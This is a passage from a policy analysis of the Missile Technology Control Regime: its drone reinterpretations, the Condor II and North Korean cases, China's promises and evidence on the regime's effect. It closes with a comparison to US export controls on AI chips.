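The regime has no penalties of its own, but a 1990 US law provides them and incorporates the MTCR's list into American arms-export rules. American regulations mark the regime's items on the US munitions list with the letters "MT", as FindLaw's *Missile Technology Control Regime* shows.

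US law punishes foreign companies that knowingly help missile programmes in countries outside the regime. If a company sells a Category II item to such a programme, the United States denies it government contracts and export licences for missile technology for two years. For a Category I item, the company loses all federal contracts and a much wider set of export licences for at least two years. If the sale substantially helped the buyer design or build missiles, the United States also bans imports of the company's products. The president can waive the penalties on national security grounds.

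Exports that a government adhering to the regime has lawfully approved are generally exempt from American sanctions. Exporters therefore have a reason to want their own government to join, and staying out has slightly more of a disadvantage than the guidelines alone would suggest. The pressure to join is still much weaker than under the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, which all the parties enforced together. The United States alone decides whom to sanction, and the threat works only on companies that want to do business with it, not on a state-owned missile factory in North Korea that has no American contracts.

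### Space rockets and the charge of a cartel

Under its guidelines, the regime does not aim to impede national space programmes, provided that they could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. But because space rockets and missiles share their technology, this assurance does not cover space-launch vehicles, which a new space power needs most. Category I explicitly includes them, and the presumption of denial applies even when the buyer's purpose is clearly civilian, such as launching weather satellites.

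The founders treated one another more leniently. The rules left existing arrangements alone, including American sales of Trident missiles to Britain and cooperation within the European Space Agency. To a country that had neither missiles nor a space programme in 1987, this looked like a cartel of established suppliers shutting out newcomers. CSIS also uses the word "cartel", as a plain description of how the regime worked.

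The charge that the regime is a cartel is only half right in the economic sense. An ordinary cartel restricts supply to raise its members' profits, whereas the partners give up sales without compensation. The guidelines also don't exempt sales between partners. National practice, however, has moved closer to the critics' description. The United States has kept its rule for buyers outside the regime, but since March 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre, it has dropped the presumption of denial for satellites and their components when the buyer is in a partner state.

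The Acronym Institute, which studies disarmament, made a more damaging criticism. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have a treaty in which countries accept limits on what they themselves may have, but missiles have only restrictions on supply. Those restrictions can work only while the regime's members alone hold the key technology, and the institute said they had lost that monopoly some time ago.

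### How drones came to count as missiles

Category I included drones by the early 1990s. The older text kept by the Federation of American Scientists covers unmanned aircraft in general and names cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones as examples. This made sense at the time, because an aircraft that doesn't have to bring a pilot home is similar to a cruise missile.

The United States later developed the Predator and Reaper drones, which fly slowly, stay up for many hours and fire small guided missiles. A Reaper can carry well over a tonne, so it falls in Category I. An F-16 fighter is faster and carries more, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot on board.

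Other suppliers filled the gap. China and Israel are not partners, and although both have pledged to follow the guidelines, American manufacturers complain that they sell under lighter restrictions. Turkey, however, has been a partner since the 1990s, and Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in 2022. Karako blames the MTCR for the absence of American ones. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I line, so Turkey could sell it without breaking the presumption of denial. American sales to Ukraine also face obstacles besides the MTCR. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Washington was still withholding large drones from Kyiv after relaxing its drone rules in September 2025, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

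Foreign availability, a refused buyer's ability to get an equivalent elsewhere, is nonetheless a serious argument against the old rule. A buyer who turns to China gets a drone without the conditions on use that Washington normally attaches, and the Chinese seller gains a long-term customer for training and spare parts.

### The 2020 reinterpretation

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement with the other partners, proposing in March 2018 that slower drones be removed from Category I. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state in charge of the effort, reported that the regime's technical experts had examined the idea extensively (Ford (2019), in *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*). The partners did not reach consensus.

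On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. That covered the Predator, the Reaper and the much larger Global Hawk. The speed limit excluded cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk, which flies slightly faster. The annex has no speed test for drones, so the United States had added a criterion that its partners had declined to adopt.

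Ford defended the decision in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, arguing that many modern drones fit the wording of Category I but pose nothing like the nuclear threat the regime was meant to address. The administration also argued on commercial grounds that the standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment.

The main objection was that a voluntary regime depends on each partner's restraint, and if its most powerful member rewrites an inconvenient rule, others may do the same. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center made this argument to Reuters. She also doubted that the change would win many sales, because Chinese and Israeli companies already dominated the market and demand was moving towards smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Senator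 Bob Menendez objected on human rights grounds. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two likely customers, had killed civilians in air strikes in Yemen.

Stohl's second prediction held up fairly well at first. CSIS reports that the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote the detailed instructions and attached conditions that slowed applications. Her first prediction is harder to assess because the partners discuss licensing in confidence. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, which made it look less like one president's whim.

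### Two more changes in 2025

On 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before leaving office, President Biden signed a memorandum that went further by covering all of Category I, including military missiles and space rockets. In it, he told officials to review sales to "certain partners with strong export control systems" more flexibly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gave strengthening allies' defences as one reason, and mentioned AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and Britain.

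The memorandum also changed the American position on factories. It still bars exports of complete production facilities, which Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology* (2025) defines as those with every capability needed to make a Category I system independently. The annex's definition is much wider, covering specialised equipment installed for "one or more phases" of production. A plant that assembles missiles from imported engines would be banned under the annex's definition but perhaps not under the memorandum. This may be the most consequential of the American changes, because the ban on factories was the only rule in the guidelines without an exception.

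Some critics wanted the change to go further. Karako points out that the presumption of denial survived and that allies still could not get help with complete factories. The United States Studies Centre objects that the public documents do not explain which partners qualify or whether a country can qualify by improving its controls, so cautious officials may refuse requests and companies may not apply. The centre does credit the reforms since 2018 with some results, including approvals of Tomahawk missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. But Washington approved the Japanese and Australian sales in 2023, before the memorandum existed, so the presumption had already weakened for its closest allies.

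On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration decided to review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, so they are no longer subject to the presumption of denial. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported that the decision cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

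Comparing drones with fighters removes the old anomaly that a government could trust Saudi Arabia with advanced jets yet be almost unable to sell it a slower aircraft with a smaller load. But the annex classes cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft, so anyone who treats drones as planes and cruise missiles as missiles needs a way to tell them apart. Weapons such as Iran's one-way attack drones, which fly slowly to a target and explode, fit both descriptions. The 2020 policy at least set a numerical threshold. Other partners could now adopt the American comparison and draw the line wherever it suits their own manufacturers.

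### Pressure for more in 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved from drones to missiles. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had used up munitions faster than American factories could replace them, and Washington wanted its allies to make more. The United States Studies Centre's 2026 paper *US-Australia relations and the future of missilery* says the MTCR remains a particular barrier to cooperation on missiles and space.

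Embree and Fein (2026) go furthest, wanting Congress to remove most of the regime's limits from American law. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, they also object that the AUKUS exemptions from export rules leave out nearly everything on the MTCR's list. They argue that the controls now benefit only the countries that ignore them, and their main evidence is that China, Iran and Russia have spread missile technology while the United States held back.

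That argument conflates two questions. Iranian and Russian sales show that the regime cannot stop every supplier, and Russia's case is especially awkward because it is a partner with a veto. Whether the remaining controls still affect countries that need Western parts is a separate question, which depends on the record of particular missile programmes. Embree and Fein have a stronger argument about allies. The presumption of denial treats Australia the same as a country with a secret weapons programme, and refusing Australia does little to slow anyone's nuclear ambitions. Karako's remedy fits this problem better, since he would reverse the presumption for close allies but keep the annex and the no-undercut policy for everyone else.

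The administration seems to be moving in that direction. A defence-industrial strategy released in August 2026 includes plans for further easing of missile technology exports to close allies, according to the Russian news site 72news's *Белый дом сообщил о планах упростить экспорт вооружений союзникам*. In November the State Department announced that it had drafted a dozen changes to its general arms-export rules, including one that would pre-approve some shipments to trusted governments. Thomas DiNanno, the official who led that work, will turn next to foreign military sales and MTCR policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

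### Numbers that outlived their reasons

The dispute over drones stems from a 500-kilogram payload threshold that has not changed since 1987. The figure represented the weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead on an inaccurate missile. At that time, a country that built ballistic missiles was probably interested in nuclear weapons too, because a missile without precise guidance needed a very large explosion to be useful. Cheap satellite navigation now lets missiles land within a few metres of their targets, which makes them useful with conventional warheads, and dozens of countries want them for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

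The threshold now covers surveillance drones that nobody would choose for a nuclear attack, but misses the small armed drones that have changed how wars are fought. South Korea's separate agreement with the United States went through a similar process publicly. In 1979 it limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. The two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres, then to 800 in 2012, and abolished it in 2021, by which time South Korea could build whatever missiles it wanted.

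Two governments could revise that limit whenever they both agreed. The missile regime has 35 partners, each with a veto, and they could not agree to move slower drones out of Category I, so the United States changed its own practice without changing the text. The partners still use the same list but no longer agree on what it requires. A fixed limit on chip performance would go out of date much faster than the missile threshold did.

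## Condor II and North Korea under missile export controls

Argentina and North Korea were both developing ballistic missiles when the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987. By 1993 Argentina had scrapped its missile, the Condor II, and joined the regime. North Korea had sold several hundred missiles by then and was teaching some of its customers to make their own. Argentina depended on foreign companies and credit that other governments could cut off, while North Korea had little that the regime's partners could take away.

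### One missile for three countries

Argentina's air force began work in 1979 on the Condor I, a small missile that would carry 400 kilograms for 150 kilometres. According to NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes, the Falklands War of 1982 led the air force to want a missile that could hit the islands from the mainland. A French arms embargo had left Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole war, and its aircraft could not stop Britain from retaking the islands. The embargo thus helped to create the Condor II programme, which other countries later tried to stop with export controls under the MTCR. The Condor II would carry 500 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres, more than three times the range at which the MTCR's strictest rules begin.

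Egypt and Iraq joined because they wanted a missile that could reach Israel. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion. Egypt, which had good relations with Washington, would help obtain the technology. Argentina would develop the solid fuel, test the prototypes and contribute the European contacts it had made while working on the Condor I. Argentina described the project as a satellite launcher, but American intelligence concluded in 1988 that Egypt and Iraq were each to get 200 missiles, according to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), a history of the regime's first decade.

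Much of the expertise came from Western Europe. A Swiss group called Consen managed the technical work. The West German firm MBB worked on guidance and on fitting the parts together, while SNIA-BPD of Italy supplied motors, Sagem of France guidance systems, and MAN of West Germany mobile launchers. In all, about twenty firms and more than 150 engineers took part. FAS counts over a dozen American companies whose equipment went into the Iraqi side of the project. Argentina finished its factory near Córdoba in 1986, and its defence minister later said that a plant in Iraq seemed to be identical (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

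### How the project fell apart

West Germany, Italy and France were founding members of the regime, but at first they did little to stop their companies from supplying the Condor II, and in the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that European firms were still doing so. Bowen blames a lack of political will and trade policies that favoured exports. Switzerland, where Consen was based, had not joined the regime. The regime's members discussed the project at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, yet Argentina was still shipping missile frames to Egypt in 1989.

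American prosecutors had more effect. They began investigating in 1986, before the regime existed, because the Condor II closely resembled the American Pershing II and some of the same European contractors had worked on both. In 1988 they charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, who later admitted illegally exporting about 200 kilograms of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. The historian Owen Sirrs, whom NTI quotes, thinks the indictment essentially broke up the network.

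Iraq stopped paying the same year, after its war with Iran ended and oil prices dipped. By one estimate, Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to finish the missile alone. Argentina's prices were rising by 40 per cent a month, and the country was $2.2 billion behind on payments on its $60 billion foreign debt. The missile also didn't work. A test in 1988 revealed serious faults, and engineers never solved its guidance problems.

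Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989. When he visited Washington that September, American officials told him that his country risked losing US credit unless it stopped the Condor II project. The air force and many senior officials opposed giving in. A year later, Menem told President Bush that he had shut the programme down, and in May 1991 the government promised to dismantle or recycle every part. It tried to find a peaceful use for the factory, but eventually tore it down and sent the critical hardware to the United States. In February 1993 the United States agreed to sell Argentina advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. Argentina joined the MTCR that year.

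### How much the controls contributed

Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the partners' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. NTI gives the embargo less credit, writing that the regime "in theory should have fragmented" the supply network. The timing supports NTI, since Egypt and Iraq had left by the end of 1989, while Washington was still pressing West Germany and Italy to fix their export controls. The smuggling case relied on ordinary American law and would probably have gone ahead without the regime.

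Because of its debt, Argentina could not replace Iraq's money, and a threat to its credit was very effective. American diplomacy explains better than debt why Argentina destroyed the hardware, because Washington kept asking for proof and offered technology in return. A government short of money could have stored the missile or sold it.

Democratisation had less effect on the project than Menem's foreign policy did. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983, but the elected government of Raúl Alfonsín kept the project going for six years because it attracted European technology and foreign cash. Menem wanted closer ties with the West, and Argentina's rivalry with Brazil was easing.

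The controls probably helped most by making the remaining technical problems harder to solve. Brazil provides cleaner evidence of this, because it never gave up its satellite rocket. Bowen reports that the partners' embargo nearly halted work on the rocket, even though Brazil had reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market. Brazil ended its military missile programmes and joined the regime in 1995. The other partners let it keep the rocket, and it became eligible to buy parts for it from them. Critics in the United States complained that the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket".

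The Condor II also exposed gaps in the regime that the partners then closed. By January 1993 the regime had grown from 7 members to 22, including Switzerland and Sweden, whose firms had helped Argentina. The US Congress passed its sanctions law in 1990 partly because of the project. The same year, the Bush administration introduced a catch-all control after discovering that officials had no legal power to stop exports of unlisted missile-related goods to Iraq.

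Iraq still had missiles, and in 1991 it fired modified Soviet-designed Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), writes that the regime's negotiators had given up on containing the Scud before they announced the rules, because about a dozen countries already had it.

### How North Korea became a supplier

Kim Il Sung decided in 1965 that North Korea should learn to produce its own ballistic missiles, according to NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview*. In the usual account, the country acquired Scud technology through Egypt around 1980 and copied it. Copying a missile means taking one apart, measuring every component, working out which materials and machines could reproduce it, and testing the result until it flies. The Scud suited this approach because its technology dated from the 1950s. North Korean engineers then used what they had learned to develop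 the Nodong, which has a range of about 1,000 kilometres.

Some experts doubt that North Korea developed its missiles alone. In October 2010 it displayed a missile that seemed to derive from a Soviet submarine weapon, which led analysts to re-examine its older missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* argues that the Scuds and Nodongs probably came from Russia. North Korea's exports show how hard it is to contain a technology that has already spread and, if Russia supplied the missiles, that a major supplier failed to control its own exports. Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime only in 1995, after North Korea had made most of its sales.

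The Iran–Iraq War created much of the demand. Iraq began firing Soviet-made Scuds at Iranian cities in 1982. Iran replied in 1985 with Scuds from Libya and Syria, and then bought more from North Korea. Egypt, Syria, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan also bought North Korean missiles over the years.

Pollack, in *Ballistic Trajectory* (2011), reconstructed this trade from the US Congressional Research Service's annual reports. The reports round deliveries to the nearest ten and group them into overlapping four-year periods, so comparing successive reports usually reveals the year of a delivery. Developing countries received roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009, more than 40 per cent of them from North Korea. Nearly 90 per cent of the total arrived by the end of 1993. A little over 120 missiles followed in the next sixteen years, almost two-thirds of them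 North Korean. The figures rest on intelligence of uneven quality and may miss secret deliveries.

North Korea sold medium-range missiles and the technology to make them to Iran in the early 1990s and Pakistan in the mid-1990s. By 1999 a Pakistani weapons laboratory was advertising missiles based on North Korean technology, and American intelligence later reported that Iran was offering at least one missile system for export. The regime's ban on selling missile factories was meant to prevent this, but North Korea had never agreed to it.

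### Why the partners could not stop the sales

North Korea had strong reasons to keep selling missiles. Its official news agency said in 1998 that the country exported them to earn foreign currency, and blamed its economic isolation by the United States for leaving it few other ways to do so. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korean companies and some of their customers, but Bowen calls these largely symbolic because North Korea was already under a comprehensive embargo. North Korea had much less credit to lose than Argentina had in 1989, and much less to gain in better relations with Washington.

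Negotiation gave the United States slightly more influence. The United States and North Korea began talks on missiles in April 1996. North Korea cancelled a Nodong test that November, reportedly under American pressure, but continued to export missiles.

Stopping shipments at sea was legally awkward. In December 2002 the Spanish navy detained a North Korean ship carrying fifteen Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead after Yemen promised it would be the last. Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the MTCR, so the sale broke no commitment under it. The United Nations Security Council later imposed binding restrictions on North Korea's missile trade and used the MTCR's list to define the banned goods, so the partners' technical work came to support much stronger rules than they had adopted themselves.

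North Korea's sales of complete missiles had collapsed long before that, and Pollack thinks falling demand explains this better than controls on supply. Iran and Pakistan could increasingly make their own missiles, and less capable buyers had bought as many as they wanted. After the 1991 Gulf War, several Arab states preferred the aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences that Western countries were willing to sell them. American pressure on buyers also reduced sales. As with CFCs, some buyers switched to a more useful substitute, in this case other weapons.

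Controls did limit what buyers could get. Pollack credits the regime and China's parallel promises with reducing the range and sophistication of the missiles on offer. North Korea could still sell liquid-fuelled missiles, but these are relatively difficult to maintain and operate.

CSIS reports that North Korea has since exported short-range missiles to Russia, an MTCR partner, and that Russia has fired them at military and civilian targets in Ukraine. The MTCR's guidelines do not forbid partners from buying missiles, but United Nations resolutions forbid these purchases.

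### When a refused buyer goes elsewhere

Saudi Arabia's first ballistic missiles are a clear example of foreign availability. In the 1980s, Saudi Arabia asked the United States for short-range Lance missiles. Washington refused, so the Saudis bought much more powerful Chinese missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres. American intelligence discovered them in 1988.

India also found another supplier. The United States persuaded France not to approve sales of rocket-engine technology to the Indian space programme, but in late 1990 Moscow agreed to supply both engines and the technology to produce them. American sanctions did not end the deal. Washington then offered Russia access to the commercial satellite-launch market and a role in the International Space Station, and in 1993 Russia promised to deliver only the engines. Speier, the former Pentagon negotiator, told the Senate in 1997 that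 Russia had continued to transfer the technology anyway and had reportedly completed 60 to 80 per cent of the transfers.

### China's promises

China was a more cooperative outsider than North Korea. It had much more trade with the West to protect, and from 1992 it repeatedly promised to restrict its missile exports.

| Year | What China did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Promised in writing to observe the MTCR's guidelines, as the United States lifted sanctions | A new dispute over M-11 missiles for Pakistan led to more sanctions |
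| 1994 | Promised not to export missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the United States lifted sanctions again | In 1996 reports emerged that China was helping Pakistan to build an M-11 factory |
| 1998 and 2000 | Promised again to halt missile exports | Chinese firms went on supplying missile-related technology to several countries |
| 2002 | Published a control list close to the MTCR's | The United States sanctioned Chinese firms in 2003 and 2004 over exports to Iran |

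The M-11 dispute was about the trade-off between payload and range. China advertised a range of 280 kilometres, but American officials calculated that the missile could exceed the threshold with a smaller warhead. China accepted this method of calculating range in 1994.

Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer the M-11 among the regime's successes, but Karp writes that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993. If Karp is right, the regime failed in a case commonly cited as a success.

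China apparently stopped selling complete missiles. Pollack's data show no Chinese deliveries to developing countries after 1992, though he warns that the public record may be incomplete. Transfers of parts and know-how seem to have continued. American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese rocket parts were still reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010, and in 2017 the United States sanctioned more Chinese firms for helping North Korea. American officials generally explain the difference by pointing out that it is easier for a government to cancel a sale of whole missiles, which it has to approve itself, than to police thousands of companies that sell steel, graphite and electronics. Spector, however, finds that so many years of transfers leave questions about how hard Beijing was trying.

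Chinese officials also thought the rules were unfair. In 1995 a vice foreign minister called it a double standard to limit missiles, which China sold, but not fighter aircraft. The United States was by far the largest exporter of conventional arms at the time.

China sought membership in 2004, but the United States vetoed it, partly out of distrust over the sales to Pakistan and partly for fear that China would weaken the standards. Karp calls this a lost opportunity, since the regime had made allowances for nearly every new member, including Brazil and South Korea. Russia's experience is a good argument for the veto. In late 1995, the year Russia joined, Jordan intercepted guidance parts from Russian submarine missiles on their way to Iraq, and Russian missile components and plans later reached Iran. American investigators found that Moscow had not approved the shipment to Iraq, but Russia's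 membership had not prevented it. Admitting China would also have given it a veto over every change to the rules.

### What researchers have found

Researchers broadly agree that the regime slowed the spread of ballistic missiles, though their methods have different weaknesses. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that the regime may temporarily reduce a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually succeeding. His book *Containing Missile Proliferation* compares programmes country by country, from Argentina and Brazil to Iran and North Korea. Researchers can use this approach to trace why a particular government stopped, but it is hard for them to separate the regime's influence from everything else affecting that government.

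Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, statistically analysed data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. The more of a country's neighbours had ballistic missiles, the more likely it was to acquire them. Norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. Surface-to-air missiles raised the probability, because ballistic missiles could get past air defences that would stop a bomber. The data cover only the regime's first ten years, which overlapped with the end of the Cold War, so the estimated effect of the norms may partly reflect reduced international tension.

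*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) compiles data on all ballistic missiles countries held in May 2017 and traces how they had spread. It concludes that the regime slowed proliferation and limited new missile powers to fairly basic missiles. It also finds that buying missiles can help a country start making its own, and that some of the regime's partners undermined its rules.

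The timing of national programmes supports the finding about basic types. Karp observed in the 1990s that only Brazil, Israel and India had advanced beyond technology derived from the Scud and another old Soviet missile. All three had started well before 1987 and had years of access to Western technology. Later starters such as Iran and Iraq did not get past what analysts called the "Scud barrier". Brazil, Israel and India may also have had stronger industries and more engineers, but export controls probably explain part of the pattern.

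By Spector's count, ten states had both weapons of mass destruction and missiles in the MTCR's strictest category by 2018: the nine nuclear powers and Syria. He argues that the regime's success should be judged by how many states have both, because it set out to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver such weapons. This measure fairly tests the original aim, but it omits the growing damage that accurate missiles do with conventional explosives.

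### Cruise missiles and armed groups

The regime did worse with cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft. The Arms Control Association counted three states with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group in 2021. The count must exclude anti-ship missiles such as Argentina's Exocets, because Bowen cites an estimate that more than seventy countries had those by 1997. Still, cruise missiles spread widely within whatever narrower class the count covers.

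Cruise missiles are harder to control because much of their technology is also used in aircraft. Satellite navigation made it possible to convert some anti-ship missiles to strike targets on land. Leading partners also made cruise missiles respectable by using them heavily from the Gulf War onwards, which weakened the case for telling other countries not to acquire them.

*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) found that MTCR membership was associated with more sophisticated arsenals of land-attack cruise missiles between 1991 and 2015. Its model first accounts for which countries acquired any of these missiles, then tests what makes an arsenal more sophisticated. The association may exist because partners trade with one another, or because countries with advanced industries were more likely to join. Either way, the association helps to explain why outsiders see the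 regime as a club.

The armed group in the Arms Control Association's count is Ansarullah, the Yemeni movement better known as the Houthis. It also has ballistic missiles. In 2017 American officials displayed the remains of one that they said Iran had made and the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia. Iran had bought production technology from North Korea. Export controls between states do little to stop a government that wants to arm a group outside its borders.

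Fewer countries now need to import ballistic missiles. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2024) reports that proliferation cases have become less common but that more countries can produce missiles themselves. About thirty states now have ballistic missiles.

### What the delay was worth

The common view, shared in some form by Bowen, Mistry and the Arms Control Association, is that the MTCR delayed missile programmes and made them more expensive but could not stop a determined state. This is probably right, but it is suspiciously hard to disprove. People can give the regime some of the credit when a country gives up, and they can always say that a country that succeeded would have done so sooner without the controls.

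A better test would compare how long a programme takes with and without foreign help. *Barriers to Proliferation And Pathways to Transfer*, Isby's working paper for a US commission on missile threats, cites a 1991 estimate that a developing country would need ten years to build a short-range ballistic missile alone and six with foreign help. By that estimate, even a perfect embargo would have delayed the missile by about four years. The delay could be longer for more advanced missiles, and shorter if the buyer found another supplier. Isby also notes that much of the necessary knowledge was already in university libraries or held by unemployed Soviet engineers.

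A 1995 forecast gives a rough check on whether the controls slowed the spread of long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies predicted that over the next fifteen years no country beyond the major nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. They relied partly on the MTCR as a barrier, and a review panel criticised them for relying on it too much. The prediction held, and North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, seven years after the forecast period ended. The controls may deserve some of the credit, but North Korea was also very poor and had trouble with the engineering.

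A delay is most useful if the government that wants the missile changes its mind or loses power before the missile is finished. Spector notes that events such as new leaders, the Soviet collapse or a country's wish to join Western institutions also contributed to nearly all of the regime's successes. When such events occurred, the regime gave diplomats a standard to insist on. In Argentina, the political change came before the Condor II worked. In North Korea, the same family stayed in power and kept paying for missiles, so the extra years only postponed the result. A four-year delay in frontier AI would cover several generations of models, but it might still be too short for a rival government to change its aims.

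## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of AI chips and the machines needed to make them. These controls are the closest counterpart to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In both cases, the suppliers of a dual-use technology use performance thresholds to identify the most sensitive items, deny export licences by default to the buyers they trust least, and hope to delay another country's programme. Unlike the MTCR, the chip controls mainly target China, and the United States writes most of the rules.

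### Who can make an AI chip

A company such as Nvidia designs the processor. A factory called a foundry prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, which project tiny patterns of light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data as fast as the processor can use it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says only the United States and a few democratic allies produce advanced chips and many of the inputs needed to make them. China now makes some advanced chips, but it is weak at every step of production. The figures for China below come from the research group Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and from Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

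| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with Google growing fast (both US) | Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | At least 340 older machines and none of the most advanced |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of advanced processors | SMIC gets usable chips about 40% of the time, against a usual 80% |
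| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | ChangXin Memory leads efforts to develop it |

Nvidia has more competition than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. But Google and Broadcom are American too, so their growth does not give a new source to buyers blocked by US export controls.

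Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports for the US Commerce Department, set the first thresholds for AI chips in October 2022. The thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 and depended partly on how quickly a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut that speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and offered the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

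A slow link makes it harder for thousands of chips to train a model together, but Chinese companies could achieve practically the same results with the new chips, according to Swanson and Tobin in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*. BIS took about a year to ban these chips, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it had used H800s to train the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025 by rivalling the best American ones. It had also acquired at least 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the controls existed.

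In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. It used this alongside total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, or about 19 for the H100 (15,800 ÷ 814). Dividing by area stops a company from evading the limit by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones.

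Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer computing cores than the H100 but fast memory. Neither measure counted memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its customers. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). BIS had to write a new formula to cover the H20, whereas the MTCR's method of calculating range could already cover China's M-11, a missile advertised as having a range just under the limit.

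American rules would achieve little if they covered only goods made in the United States, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. BIS therefore also claims authority, under its "foreign direct product rule", over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. It used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing in 2022. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the December 2024 changes, which extended the rule to more chipmaking tools and added country-wide controls on HBM. The MTCR has no equivalent rule, since each of its partners controls only its own exports.

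BIS also keeps a list of companies to which exports need a licence, even for less sensitive goods. The list is easier to avoid because it covers only the companies and subsidiaries BIS has named. For example, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, so Honor could work with American suppliers again.

### The diffusion rule and the return of sales to China

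In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" to control the spread of AI chips worldwide. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, most other countries could buy up to a national cap, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the exempt countries, which included Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands but not Poland, Israel or India. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

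Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025, shortly before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration also reversed itself on the H20. It began requiring licences in April 2025, then agreed that summer to approve sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Former officials objected to trading security decisions for revenue, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Chinese government, by then less keen to buy, raised security concerns about the H20 and restricted imports.

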